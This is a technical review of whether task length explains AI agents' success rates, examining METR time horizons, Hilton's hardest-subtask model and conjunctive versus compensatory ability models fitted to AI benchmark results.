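*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about length. The researchers pooled results from METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, and estimated each task's difficulty from the language models' successes and failures alone. On METR's tasks, the estimated difficulty accounted for 81% of the variance in log human time. The relationship was close to a straight line, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

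This is impressive evidence for length, because the fitting did not force difficulty to follow human time. It is also compatible with Moss's large residuals. METR's tasks range from one second to 16 hours, and even an imprecise predictor can tell seconds from hours. If the log times were spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.81 would still leave a typical error of a factor of about 4, close to Moss's 4.7. The straight line is also compatible with Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch. The interval from 2 to 30 minutes covers only about 4 of the range's 16 doublings, so a line can fit poorly there and still fit well overall.

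Liu and colleagues then used the line to predict human times on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. The R² was only 0.45, but 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time. The errors were therefore probably smaller than on METR's tasks, even though the R² there was 0.81. They had removed the challenges that no language model solved, because they could not estimate their difficulty reliably. The test thus excluded the challenges that were hardest for AI, including any that might have been quick for people.

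The typical error at a given length is a better guide than R² to whether length is enough to predict success, because a benchmark designer can raise R² just by adding very short and very long tasks.

### Tasks that an agent always solves or never solves

Repeated runs also show that length doesn't account for all of a task's difficulty, and they do so without any estimate of that difficulty. If length determined the chance of success and runs were independent, an agent would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on most tasks near its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of results were unanimous, meaning that an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed. About 60% would be expected if each agent's success rate on a task were the one predicted from the time humans take to complete it.

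Much of the expected 60% comes from easy cases. An agent with a two-hour horizon should almost always solve a ten-second task, and a weak agent should almost always fail a ten-hour one. Tasks close to the horizon are a harder test. METR reports how GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been even on every task, six independent runs would all have had the same outcome on only 3% of them.

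A 50% success rate at a given task length mostly reflects a mix of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, rather than a 50% chance on each task.

Giving each task its own difficulty explains only part of this agreement, so Nguyen and Fithian also let an agent's runs on the same task correlate. Some tasks must therefore suit particular agents better or worse than the agents' overall ability would suggest, which is a reason to consider more than one ability per agent. It is not evidence for multiplying rather than adding, because a compensatory model with two abilities would also make some tasks unusually hard for some agents. Agreement between runs alone also doesn't show whether an agent's chances are low at one step or at many.

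### Where length is a poor predictor

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For other benchmarks, METR treated time horizons as meaningful only if success fell clearly as tasks got longer. It excluded a benchmark if more than half of the agents had a slope β below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

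Length was a poor predictor of success on questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A simple extrapolation would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Each doubling in the length of those parts lowered the success rate by less than 1 percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect.

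However, a video's length can differ greatly from the time a person needs to answer a question about it. A person can skip through an hour-long recording and answer in a few minutes, and METR found no readily available data on how long people take. METR suspects that answering questions about longer videos doesn't take more basic steps. The video results are therefore stronger evidence against replacing human time with a convenient measure of length than against human time itself. The same analysis found that the price of a freelance programming job did not significantly predict whether the o1 language model could do it.

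On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, success fell much more steeply with human time than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the long problems there are also harder in other ways. If so, length predicts success well because it correlates with those other sources of difficulty. A steep curve therefore makes length a good predictor but doesn't show that the extra length causes the extra failures.

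Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, provide the broadest test outside software of whether the time a task takes people predicts AI success. They took more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings of language models' answers from people with experience of the work. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. The raters also reported how long the task takes people.

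Overall, 60% of the answers succeeded, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a success rate of 60% down to about 53%. In about half of the 22 job families, including legal work and food preparation, the effect of length was not distinguishable from zero. For METR's data, Mertens and colleagues estimated a larger drop of 1.08 in log-odds per tenfold increase. METR's own average for individual agents is steeper still, at 0.6 per doubling, or about 2.0 per tenfold increase.

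Mertens and colleagues considered whether errors in the reported times could have flattened the curve, as random errors in a predictor usually do. The median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to reduce a true slope of 1.08 to 0.27, but METR's figures for expert estimates imply a factor of about 2. The survey's raters may have been less accurate than METR's experts, but they would have to be much less accurate to explain the whole difference. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data also lowered the slope only slightly, from 1.08 to 0.99.

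The difference may come more from the format of the tasks than from whether the job is in software, since the slope for computing and mathematical occupations in the survey was 0.29, almost the same as the overall figure. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the language model replied once, in at most 700 words. It didn't have to find files, run programs or recover from its own earlier actions. These conditions remove many of the steps at which an agent could fail, so a task that takes a person two days might be little harder for the language model than one that takes an hour. The survey is therefore better evidence about written answers than about agents that work through a long task.

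A flat curve also makes the time horizon hard to interpret. In this survey, the length of task that the best language models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than in METR's data. Yet success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When length barely affects success, a small general improvement greatly increases the task length at which models succeed half the time. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this reason.

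METR's newest tasks suggest another limit on how well task length predicts success. Newsroom America reports that METR asked language models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work depends on judgment, and a program can't easily check the result. If an agent can finish a week of programming but not a shorter task of this kind, no single time horizon describes its ability at both.

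### More than length, but not necessarily a weakest link

The residuals, the unanimous runs and the differences between kinds of work all show that tasks differ in more than length, but they don't show that tasks have a weakest link. A task can be unusually hard for its length because one step is very hard, or because every step is somewhat harder than usual. For example, the instructions might be vague throughout, or the programming language might be unfamiliar.

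Large residuals are consistent with Hilton's idea that the hardest subtask determines how hard a task is, but they would be just as large if the hard tasks were hard throughout. In the earlier ten-step example, the success rate was 48% whether the risk was spread evenly or concentrated in one step. Even a model with a separate difficulty for each task would give two such tasks of the same length the same difficulty, although only one of them has a weakest link.

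## Could the hardest subtask explain why longer tasks fail more often?

It could. Jacob Hilton proposed a model in which longer tasks fail more often because their hardest subtask tends to be harder. The model's predicted curve of success rate against task length is close to the ones METR measured. But accumulated errors can produce exactly the same curve if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, so success rates at different lengths cannot show which explanation is right.

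### A contest between two largest numbers

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* starts from the idea that a task with more subtasks has more chances to include a very hard one. As a crude approximation, Hilton treats a task as being as hard as its hardest subtask. Suppose each subtask's difficulty is a random number from a fixed distribution, for example a number between 0 and 1. Task T gets n_T draws, and agent M gets n_M draws from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its largest draw is higher than the task's largest draw.

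All n_M + n_T numbers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and n_M of them belong to the agent. The chance of success is therefore

P = n_M / (n_M + n_T) = σ(log n_M − log n_T),

whatever the distribution. An agent with 30 draws has a 75% chance on a task with 10 draws and a 25% chance on a task with 90.

Hilton then assumes that n_T is proportional to human time t. The agent's time horizon h is the length at which the task has as many draws as the agent, which gives

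P = h / (h + t) = σ(log h − log t).

This is METR's logistic curve with its slope fixed at 1 per natural-log unit of task length, or 0.69 per doubling. The horizon is the only number left to estimate for each agent.

The model predicts a one-in-three chance of success at twice the 50% horizon and one in nine at eight times that horizon. A constant risk per minute would give one in four and one in 256. Hilton's curve also puts the 80% horizon at exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, rather than the roughly one third implied by constant risk. METR's original estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for the 80% horizon and 59 minutes for the 50% horizon, a ratio of almost a quarter, although a third is within the margin of error according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*

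Hilton took the idea of competing draws from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of AIs that play the board game Hex. A player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time, as it would if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computing power and the highest number won. The analogy is looser for tasks, because the agent has no opponent searching for ways to beat it.

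### How close are the slopes to 1?

Hilton tested the prediction by running METR's code on the results of 14 agents and of the human professionals. The table shows some of the resulting slopes, along with two for later agents from *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, converted to the same scale. All slopes are negated, so a larger number means success falls faster as tasks get longer.

| Respondent | Slope per doubling of length | Slope in natural logarithms |
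|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (later) | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (later) | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Human professionals | 0.39 | 0.56 |

The slopes for Hilton's 14 agents range from 0.71 to 1.13 and average 0.86, with 12 of them below 1. Hilton attributes the shortfall to noise in the human times, which flattens the fitted curve.

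The errors that METR measured are about the right size to explain this. If each task has roughly the number of timings assumed earlier, and log times are spread evenly over METR's range, the errors would lower a true slope of 1 to a little under 0.9. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that, until March 2026, METR's code also mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this mistake would bring most of Hilton's slopes a little closer to 1.

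The constant-risk curve must be flattened more to match these results. Its slope is about 1.4 at the 50% point, and the same errors would lower it only to about 1.1, which is still steeper than the slopes of 13 of the 14 agents.

Noise in the recorded task times does not explain the human slope of 0.56, because people and agents attempted tasks with the same recorded times. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* suggests that the human curve may be flatter because it mixes people of different ability. In Hilton's model, this would explain the slope only if ability varied widely, with one standard deviation corresponding to roughly a factor of eight in time horizon.

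Claude Opus 4.5's slope of 0.58 is also far from the prediction, but a single agent's slope is unreliable because a few surprising failures on easy tasks can flatten its curve. Hilton also made a weaker prediction, that different agents should have similar slopes on the same set of tasks. METR supported this by finding that one shared slope best predicted performance on unfamiliar tasks. However, this finding doesn't favor the hardest-subtask explanation over constant risk, which also gives every agent a curve of the same shape.

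### Other ways to get the same curve

Hilton's formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rate competitors from their wins and losses. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of it. One, which resembles Hilton's, assumes that each competitor's performance is the maximum of many random influences. If performance is instead the average of those influences, the result is a model based on the normal curve, and in practice the two models usually fit almost equally well. A good logistic fit is therefore weak evidence that maxima are involved.

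Toby Ord gave an even simpler derivation in a comment on Hilton's post. Each side puts its tickets into a hat, and the owner of the one ticket drawn wins. This gives the same chances as Hilton's derivation but doesn't involve a hardest subtask.

Ord welcomed the idea of subtasks with varying difficulty but found it odd to compare the agent's largest number with the task's. A more natural model, Ord suggested, would have the agent face the subtasks one by one, with a chance of success equal to

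P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n.

Each p_i depends on the agent's skill and on how hard that subtask is. If all the p_i are equal, this is Ord's constant-risk model. If one is much lower than the rest, the hardest subtask decides the outcome. Ord was not sure what curve would result in general.

If the chances of success on the subtasks vary independently, the average success rate on tasks with n subtasks is p̄ⁿ, where p̄ is the average chance of success on a subtask. This is because the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. The result is the constant-risk curve again. For example, an agent that cannot do 2% of all subtasks and never fails the others solves about half of all tasks with 34 subtasks, and every failure comes from a subtask it cannot do. An agent with a 2% risk of failing each subtask has the same curve, although none of its tasks has a weakest link.

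Accumulated errors can likewise produce Hilton's curve. Zhao proves that any logistic curve of METR's kind with a slope of at most 1 could be an average over tasks that each have a constant risk. When the slope is exactly 1, the calculation is short. Let λ be a task's risk of failure per minute, so that the agent completes t minutes with chance e^(−λt). If λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate is

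∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = h / (h + t),

with the integral running from 0 to infinity. In this version nothing depends on the hardest subtask, and longer tasks fail more often only because the agent has more time to make a mistake. Zhao's result doesn't cover slopes above 1, but only two of Hilton's 14 agents exceed 1, one of them by just 0.01.

Hilton did not present the model as complete. The constant-risk model leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, while Hilton's leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. In an ideal model, longer tasks would have both more subtasks and harder ones. Hilton expected the data to be too noisy to estimate the extra parameters and recommended continuing to fit ordinary two-parameter logistic curves.

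### Does a task keep its draws?

Hilton's model also does not specify whether a task keeps its random numbers from one run to the next. If the agent and the task both drew new numbers for every run, every task at the agent's horizon would have a 50% chance of success, and repeated runs would agree far less often than they do.

It seems more realistic to keep each task's drawn difficulties fixed, since its subtasks do not change. Tasks of the same length then differ in difficulty because some contain a harder subtask than others. On a scale where each doubling of the number of draws adds log 2 to the typical maximum, the largest draw follows a Gumbel distribution, the standard distribution for maxima. Its standard deviation is π/√6, or 1.28, which corresponds to a factor of 3.6 in length. Adding errors in human times of the size METR measured raises the factor to about 4.3, close to the 4.7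 that Moss estimated from agents' results.

The match is encouraging evidence for Hilton's model, but the constant-risk mixture produces it too, because the logarithm of an exponentially distributed risk also has a standard deviation of 1.28.

Both versions also predict that the chance of success on individual tasks at the horizon is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so six runs would all succeed on one task in seven and all fail on another one in seven. METR found unanimous runs on two-thirds of tasks near GPT-5's horizon, well above the predicted two-sevenths, so a single number of draws per agent is not enough to describe the results.

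### From random draws to component difficulties

Hilton's model describes a task by its length, but it is easy to extend to tasks with known components. Give component k a difficulty b_k and let it contribute e^(b_k) draws. These numbers need not be whole, because the formula that Hamilton and colleagues derive from comparing maxima works for any positive number. The task's draws are the sum of its components' draws, so with θ = log n_M,

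P = σ(θ − log(e^(b₁) + … + e^(b_K))).

The task's difficulty is now the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, also called a soft maximum. It is never below the hardest component's difficulty and is at most log K above it. The difference reaches log K when all K components are equally hard.

A task with three components of difficulties 0, 0 and 3 has a total difficulty of log(1 + 1 + e³) = 3.1, so the two easy components add only 0.1 to the hardest. A task with twenty components of difficulty 0 has a total difficulty of log 20 = 3.0. None of its components is hard, but with twenty random draws, at least one is likely to be high. The model can therefore assign almost the same difficulty to a task with a few components, one of them hard, as to a task with many easy components.

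The extended model is still conjunctive because the agent's largest number has to beat every component. The chance of success on a single component is σ(θ − b_k), as in the Rasch model. These chances do not multiply because the agent uses the same number against every component. An agent with a high number on a particular run is likely to pass them all, whereas in the product model its luck on one component has no effect on the others. For two components, the soft-maximum formula is the product formula without the mixed term in the denominator, so the chance of success is somewhat higher.

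### Why weaker agents reveal more

The product of Rasch components gives different results for the same two tasks. The agent has the same ability on every component:

| Agent's ability | Soft maximum: (0, 0, 3) | Soft maximum: twenty zeros | Product: (0, 0, 3) | Product: twenty zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.064 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

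For a strong agent, the four chances are almost identical. When every component's chance of failure is small, each is approximately e^(b_k − θ), and the task's chance of failure is approximately the sum of the components' chances. Both models then depend on the components only through the sum of e^(b_k), so a strong agent's results can't show whether the difficulty lies in one component or is spread over twenty.

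Under the product model, a weak agent with ability 1 is 33 times as likely to solve the task with one hard component as the task with twenty moderate ones. It mainly needs to get lucky once on the first task, but the second requires it to succeed at twenty moderately risky steps in a row. In eight attempts at each task, it has a 41% chance of solving the first at least once and a 1.5% chance of solving the second.

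Success rates at different lengths combine results from many tasks, so they may not distinguish tasks with one hard component from tasks with many easy ones. Human time may not distinguish them either. If the time people need for a component is proportional to e^(b_k), where b_k is its difficulty, one hard component can take as long as twenty easy ones, and the two kinds of task have nearly the same length. Length could then predict success well even if a single hard component caused most of the failures, so a good fit to length cannot refute the weakest-link account.

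If the longer tasks in METR's collection also tend to have harder parts, the effect of length is difficult to separate from the effect of the hardest part. METR's tasks are meant to be coherent pieces of work that cannot be trivially split up, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. A typical example is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* similarly suggests that very long tasks on METR's trend might be more like proving a tricky theorem than doing a long series of simple jobs.

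Comparing weak and strong agents on the same task is a better test of the task's structure than one low success rate, which might only mean that the task is harder than expected. Between abilities 1 and 5, the log-odds of success under the product model rise by about 1.1 per unit of ability for the task with one hard component, and by about 2.1 for the task with twenty easy ones. Under the soft maximum, they rise by 1 for both. An analyst could look for such differences by giving each task its own slope. METR lists this as a reasonable change to its model but has not tried it, and its usual fits allow slopes to differ only between agents.

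## Has a conjunctive model fitted AI results better than its rivals?

The clearest result in favor of the conjunctive form comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that a conjunctive model with two abilities predicted language models' answers to planning questions better than a compensatory model did. But their compensatory model had no item weights, so it could not really use a second ability. The comparison is good evidence that the questions draw on more than one ability, but much weaker evidence that those abilities multiply. Most other researchers who have fitted conjunctive models to AI results assumed the form rather than testing it.

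### Two abilities in planning

The questions come from ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of formally described puzzles, such as moving packages between cities by truck and airplane. It has 1,040 questions, 130 of each of eight kinds, and a program checks the answers. Huang and colleagues tested eleven open-weight language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, under three conditions: answering directly, answering after writing out their reasoning, and answering inside an agent program that let them keep notes on the states they had explored. Three models had no usable runs in the agent condition. Each pairing of a model with a condition counts as one respondent.

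Huang and colleagues fitted models with one to four abilities in both forms. This comparison used an earlier set of nine language models under all three conditions, for a total of 27 respondents and 28,080 answers. They held back a fifth of the answers at a time and predicted them from the rest. The held-out loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

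| Abilities | Form | Parameters | Held-out loss | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1,089 | 0.357 | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| 2 | Compensatory | 2,178 | 0.353 | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| 2 | Conjunctive | 2,178 | 0.325 | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| 3 | Compensatory | 3,267 | 0.352 | 25,071 | 25,715 |
| 3 | Conjunctive | 3,267 | 0.321 | 22,824 | 23,468 |
| 4 | Compensatory | 4,356 | 0.352 | 27,171 | 28,030 |
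| 4 | Conjunctive | 4,356 | 0.319 | 24,773 | 25,632 |

Huang and colleagues chose the two-ability conjunctive model, which has the lowest AIC and BIC. Its predictions are consistently but modestly better. It correctly predicted 86.1% of the held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for the two-ability compensatory model.

The fitted difficulties suggest what the two abilities are. Each number below is relative to the average kind of question:

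| The question asks for | Difficulty on the first ability | Difficulty on the second ability |
|---|---|---|
| All actions that are possible now | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| The first invalid step in a plan | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| A good next action | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| The effects of an action | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| A fact that every successful plan must make true | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| A simplified plan | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| An action that can never become possible | −1.1 | 3.6 |
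| Whether facts can ever become true | −1.6 | 0.5 |

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which means judging what an action requires and what it changes. They call the second structural enumeration, which means working through everything that could ever happen in the puzzle. In one puzzle, a language model had to name an action that can never become possible. One correct answer was unloading a package from an airplane at a place without an airport. The language model instead named a flight that could have left immediately, because it had mistaken one of the airports for an ordinary location.

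Only the first ability grew with the size of the language model. In a regression on the logarithm of the number of parameters, the coefficient was 4.34 for the first ability and 0.07 for the second. Writing out the reasoning was associated with a gain of 1.81 in the first ability and a loss of 0.39 in the second. Keeping notes was associated with a gain of 1.97 in the first and a loss of 1.19 in the second. If this pattern holds for stronger systems, developers could see steady progress on many planning questions while others barely improve. However, Huang and colleagues did not test the largest proprietary language models, so the second ability may start to grow at larger sizes.

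### A rival without weights

The compensatory model with two abilities was

P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d).

The abilities enter this formula only through their sum. If Θ stands for θ₁ + θ₂, the formula becomes σ(Θ − d), which is the Rasch model with one ability. A third or fourth ability would just add another term to the sum, which is why the compensatory rows of the first table are so similar. The small improvement from 0.357 to 0.353 probably comes from the fitting method, which pulls every estimated ability and difficulty toward a typical value but pulls a sum of two numbers less strongly than a single number.

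The conjunctive model also has no weights, but it can make one component so easy that it hardly affects the result. Suppose that one respondent has abilities of 2 and 0, another has 0 and 2, and an item requires only the first skill, at difficulty 0. Their true chances of success are 0.88 and 0.50. A conjunctive model with difficulties of 0 and −5 for the two skills gives 0.87 and 0.50, while the unweighted sum gives both respondents the same chance on every item.

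The conjunctive model would therefore fit much better on a test in which each item required just one skill, even though such a test can't show whether one skill compensates for another. A compensatory model with weights, σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d), would fit that test just as well by setting a₂ to 0. This is the usual form of the compensatory model, and the one Tamano and colleagues compare with the product. Bolt and Lall's comparison instead gave the compensatory model an unfair advantage. Even in fair comparisons, the two models are often nearly indistinguishable on human tests.

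Another analysis by Huang and colleagues suggests that a weighted compensatory model might predict the answers much better than the unweighted one did. They ran a principal component analysis, which describes the respondents' accuracy on the eight kinds of question by a few weighted sums. Two components accounted for 88% of the variance. In an earlier version of the analysis, the second component alone accounted for about 25%. They acknowledge that the components do not show whether the abilities multiply.

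Two tests shuffled the data 1,000 times each, one by rearranging the question types and the other by rearranging the right and wrong answers. The conjunctive model fitted the real data better than it fitted any shuffled version, so the structure is very unlikely to be accidental. But neither test compared the conjunctive model with a rival, and a weighted compensatory model might well have passed both.

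There is a simpler rival too. If the respondents hardly differ in the second ability, its factor is nearly the same for all of them on a given item, and the product becomes

P ≈ c × σ(θ₁ − b₁).

A model with one ability and a ceiling, c, for each item would suit questions that even the best respondents often get wrong, for example because the wording is confusing or the checker rejects some good answers. This explanation is plausible because the second ability stays flat as size increases, but Huang and colleagues did not fit such a model.

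### The penalty for extra parameters

The BIC result is even less secure than the choice of rival suggests. AIC and BIC differ only in their penalties, 2k and k log n for k parameters and n observations, so

BIC − AIC = k(log n − 2).

For the model with one ability, BIC exceeds AIC by 21,459.5 − 21,244.7 = 214.8. This difference equals the number of parameters times (log n − 2), where n is the sample size used in BIC. Dividing by the 1,089 parameters gives 0.197, so log n is 2.197 and n is 9. The other rows give the same n. There were nine language models in this comparison, but 27 respondents and 28,080 answers.

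The choice between AIC and BIC decides which model is preferred. Without the AIC penalty, the misfit is 19,066.7 for the model with one ability and 16,622.2 for the conjunctive model with two. The second ability thus reduces the misfit by 2,444.5 and adds 1,089 parameters, a reduction of 2.245 per added parameter. AIC favors the conjunctive model because its penalty is only 2 per parameter. BIC's penalty is log n per parameter, so it favors the conjunctive model only if n is 9 or less.

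| n | Penalty for the extra parameters | Model with the lower BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2,393 | Two abilities, by 52 |
| 10 | 2,508 | One ability, by 63 |
| 27 | 3,589 | One ability, by 1,145 |
| 28,080 | 11,154 | One ability, by 8,710 |

The preference for a second ability is hardly evidence that one exists, because it reverses when n is 10 instead of 9. An n of 9 is defensible, since a language model's results under three conditions are not independent.

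AIC does not depend on n, and it favors the conjunctive model over the model with one ability by 266.5. But AIC depends on the parameter count, which is uncertain here. The compensatory model with two abilities nominally has 2,178 parameters, but its predictions depend only on sums of them, so it effectively has 1,089. With the smaller count, its misfit of 18,676.8 would give an AIC of 20,854.8, lower than the conjunctive model's 20,978.2. In other words, a model with one ability and slightly looser estimates would have had a lower AIC than the conjunctive model. Neither count is quite right, because AIC assumes that the fit minimizes the misfit alone, whereas this method also pulls the estimates toward typical values.

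Held-out loss is better evidence because it requires neither a sample size nor a parameter count. A redundant parameter raises the loss only if it makes the predictions worse. The conjunctive form had the lower held-out loss with two, three and four abilities. With two, the gap of 0.028 per answer adds up to about 780 units of log-likelihood over all 28,080 answers, far too much to attribute to chance in individual answers. It is unclear how much the gap would vary with a different set of language models, since there were only nine. Huang and colleagues also do not report how much it varied between the five cross-validation folds.

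The conjunctive model with four abilities had slightly lower held-out loss than the one with two. Huang and colleagues preferred two because adding the second ability brought 85% of the total improvement and because two abilities are easier to interpret. Those are sensible reasons to use the smaller model, but they don't show that planning has exactly two components.

### What the predictions covered

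Huang and colleagues held out single answers at random. For each held-out answer, the fitting data included that respondent's answers to most other questions and about 20 other respondents' answers to the same question. Those other respondents often included the same language model under another condition. The test therefore covers only language models and questions that were already in the fitting data.

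The items are also single questions rather than long agent tasks. Even in the condition with notes, the agent had at most 20 minutes per question and could only read and edit files in its workspace. Huang and colleagues did not include human time as a predictor, so their study cannot show whether a conjunctive model would predict better than one based on task length.

The closest measure of length in the data is the number of actions in a plan that solves the underlying puzzle. Questions about puzzles with longer plans tended to be easier on the second ability, with a correlation of −0.28, and slightly harder on the first, with a correlation of 0.11. Longer plans therefore don't explain why some questions are hard on the second ability. But plan length is a poor measure of the work a question requires. Whether an airplane can ever land at a certain place may be obvious even if delivering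 all the packages takes 30 steps. The −0.28 correlation also combines all eight kinds of question and accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks.

### Supplying the enumeration

Huang and colleagues also tested their interpretation of the second ability experimentally. If some questions are hard because a language model cannot list what is reachable, then giving it the list should help on those questions. A planning program worked out which facts or actions were reachable and supported each conclusion with a sequence of actions or a proof. The researchers then gave these results to Qwen3.5-27B along with the question. The method resembles Whitely's analogy experiment, where people received the correct rule and only had to choose the answer.

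They compared this with two other kinds of help. In one, the language model wrote and ran its own program to do the enumeration. In the other, it analyzed its failures and tried again. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly:

| The question asks for | Reasoning only | Verified enumeration | Own program | Failure analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether facts can ever become true | 56.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 63.1 |
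| A fact that every successful plan must make true | 53.8 | 52.3 | 22.3 | 65.4 |
| An action that can never become possible | 6.9 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| All actions that are possible now | 39.2 | 43.8 | 27.7 | 46.9 |
| The effects of an action | 76.2 | 74.6 | 13.1 | 82.3 |
| The first invalid step in a plan | 93.1 | 94.6 | 55.4 | 96.2 |

On the reachability questions (the first row), the verified enumeration raised accuracy by 13 percentage points. The enumeration's content mattered, since irrelevant text of the same length made no difference and a false enumeration lowered accuracy by 23 points. When Huang and colleagues added the results to the two-ability model, the 95% interval for the change in the second ability was 0.22 to 0.80, while the interval for the first ability included zero. Gemma-4-12B, from a different developer, improved from 46.9% to 66.2% on the same questions, and again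 only the second ability changed.

The researchers had predicted that more evidence would always help, but a partial enumeration cut accuracy on the reachability questions from 55.4% to 36.9%, perhaps because the language model treated missing facts as unreachable.

More seriously, only one of the three kinds of question that are hard mainly on the second ability improved much. Accuracy on questions about facts that every plan must make true did not improve at all. Questions about impossible actions are by far the hardest on the second ability, and the language model still failed 90% of them when it was given the reachable actions. If the second ability were mainly the ability to produce a list, accuracy on those questions should have improved the most. The second ability may also involve something else, such as finding what is absent from a long list.

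Failure analysis also raised the second ability, by 0.45 to 0.71, although it supplied no enumeration. This contradicts Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the second ability responds only to where the enumeration happens. Unlike the verified enumeration, failure analysis raised the first ability as well.

The language model's own programs usually failed because they described or enumerated the puzzle wrongly, which happened on 68 of the 130 reachability questions. In the 325 cases across all eight kinds of question where the program's enumeration was correct, the final answer was always correct. So the language model could use a correct enumeration from its own program, but it often couldn't write a program that produced one.

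The experiment shows that the second ability corresponds to something a researcher can change separately, at least on reachability questions, so it is more than a statistical convenience. It doesn't show that the abilities multiply, because a weighted compensatory model would also predict that extra help with enumeration raises accuracy on questions that rely on it.

### Conjunctive fits to other AI results

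An earlier application used agents that search a simulated arena for a reward. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) modeled how 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics competition performed on 69 tasks. They multiplied the chance of navigating successfully by the chance of seeing the reward, since an agent that cannot see gains nothing from moving well. The reward's distance and position determined how hard it was to navigate to, and its size determined how hard it was to see. Because these demands were known in advance, they could estimate each agent's two abilities from that agent's results alone.

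The model predicted results on held-out tasks better than the agent's overall success rate did, for agents that succeeded 20% to 70% of the time. That baseline is easy to beat because it gives the same prediction for every task. Almost any model that takes the size and distance of the reward into account could do better, including one that adds the two abilities.

Burden and colleagues also tested whether such a model can find a known weakness. One team simulated 30 agents, and a second team tried to describe them from their results without knowing how they worked. The descriptions were correct about 75% of the time. The second team was especially good at finding the flaw in agents with a single weak ability, but it did not detect agents that imitated an understanding of hidden objects by going to where the reward had last been visible.

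*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applied measurement layouts, the same family of models, to language-model agents in social situations. The layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression, which adds its predictors, and worse than XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For some agents, all three did worse than predicting the agent's average score. This shows that a model built around named abilities does not always predict better than a general-purpose method. It is not a direct comparison between adding abilities and multiplying them, because measurement layouts can do both.

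The largest conjunctive fit is to mathematics. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted the DINA model to 2,765 language models' answers to 903 difficult competition problems. They grouped the problems by text similarity, which gave 28 skills and a first Q-matrix, and then used the answers to revise the matrix. For example, the first version listed the range of functions as the only skill required for a problem about the smallest distance between a curve and a point. The revised version added solving equations, which the solution requires.

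The revision shows that the method can find plausible skills, but the study does not test whether those skills combine conjunctively. The first Q-matrix gave every problem exactly one skill, so requiring all of a problem's skills was the same as requiring any of them. Liu and colleagues chose DINA because multi-step mathematics seems to require several skills together, and they did not compare it with other forms. By DINA's estimate, even language models with all the required skills failed about half the time, so the 28 skills leave much of the failure unexplained. Language models' average mastery had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their plain accuracy, so the skill profiles add detail about strengths and weaknesses but hardly change the overall ranking.

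### A model that could have chosen between the forms

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, used a formula that can move gradually from compensation to the weakest link. Let m_k be the respondent's ability minus the item's demand for skill k. With K skills, the chance of success is σ(z), where

z = α − (1/τ) × log[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K].

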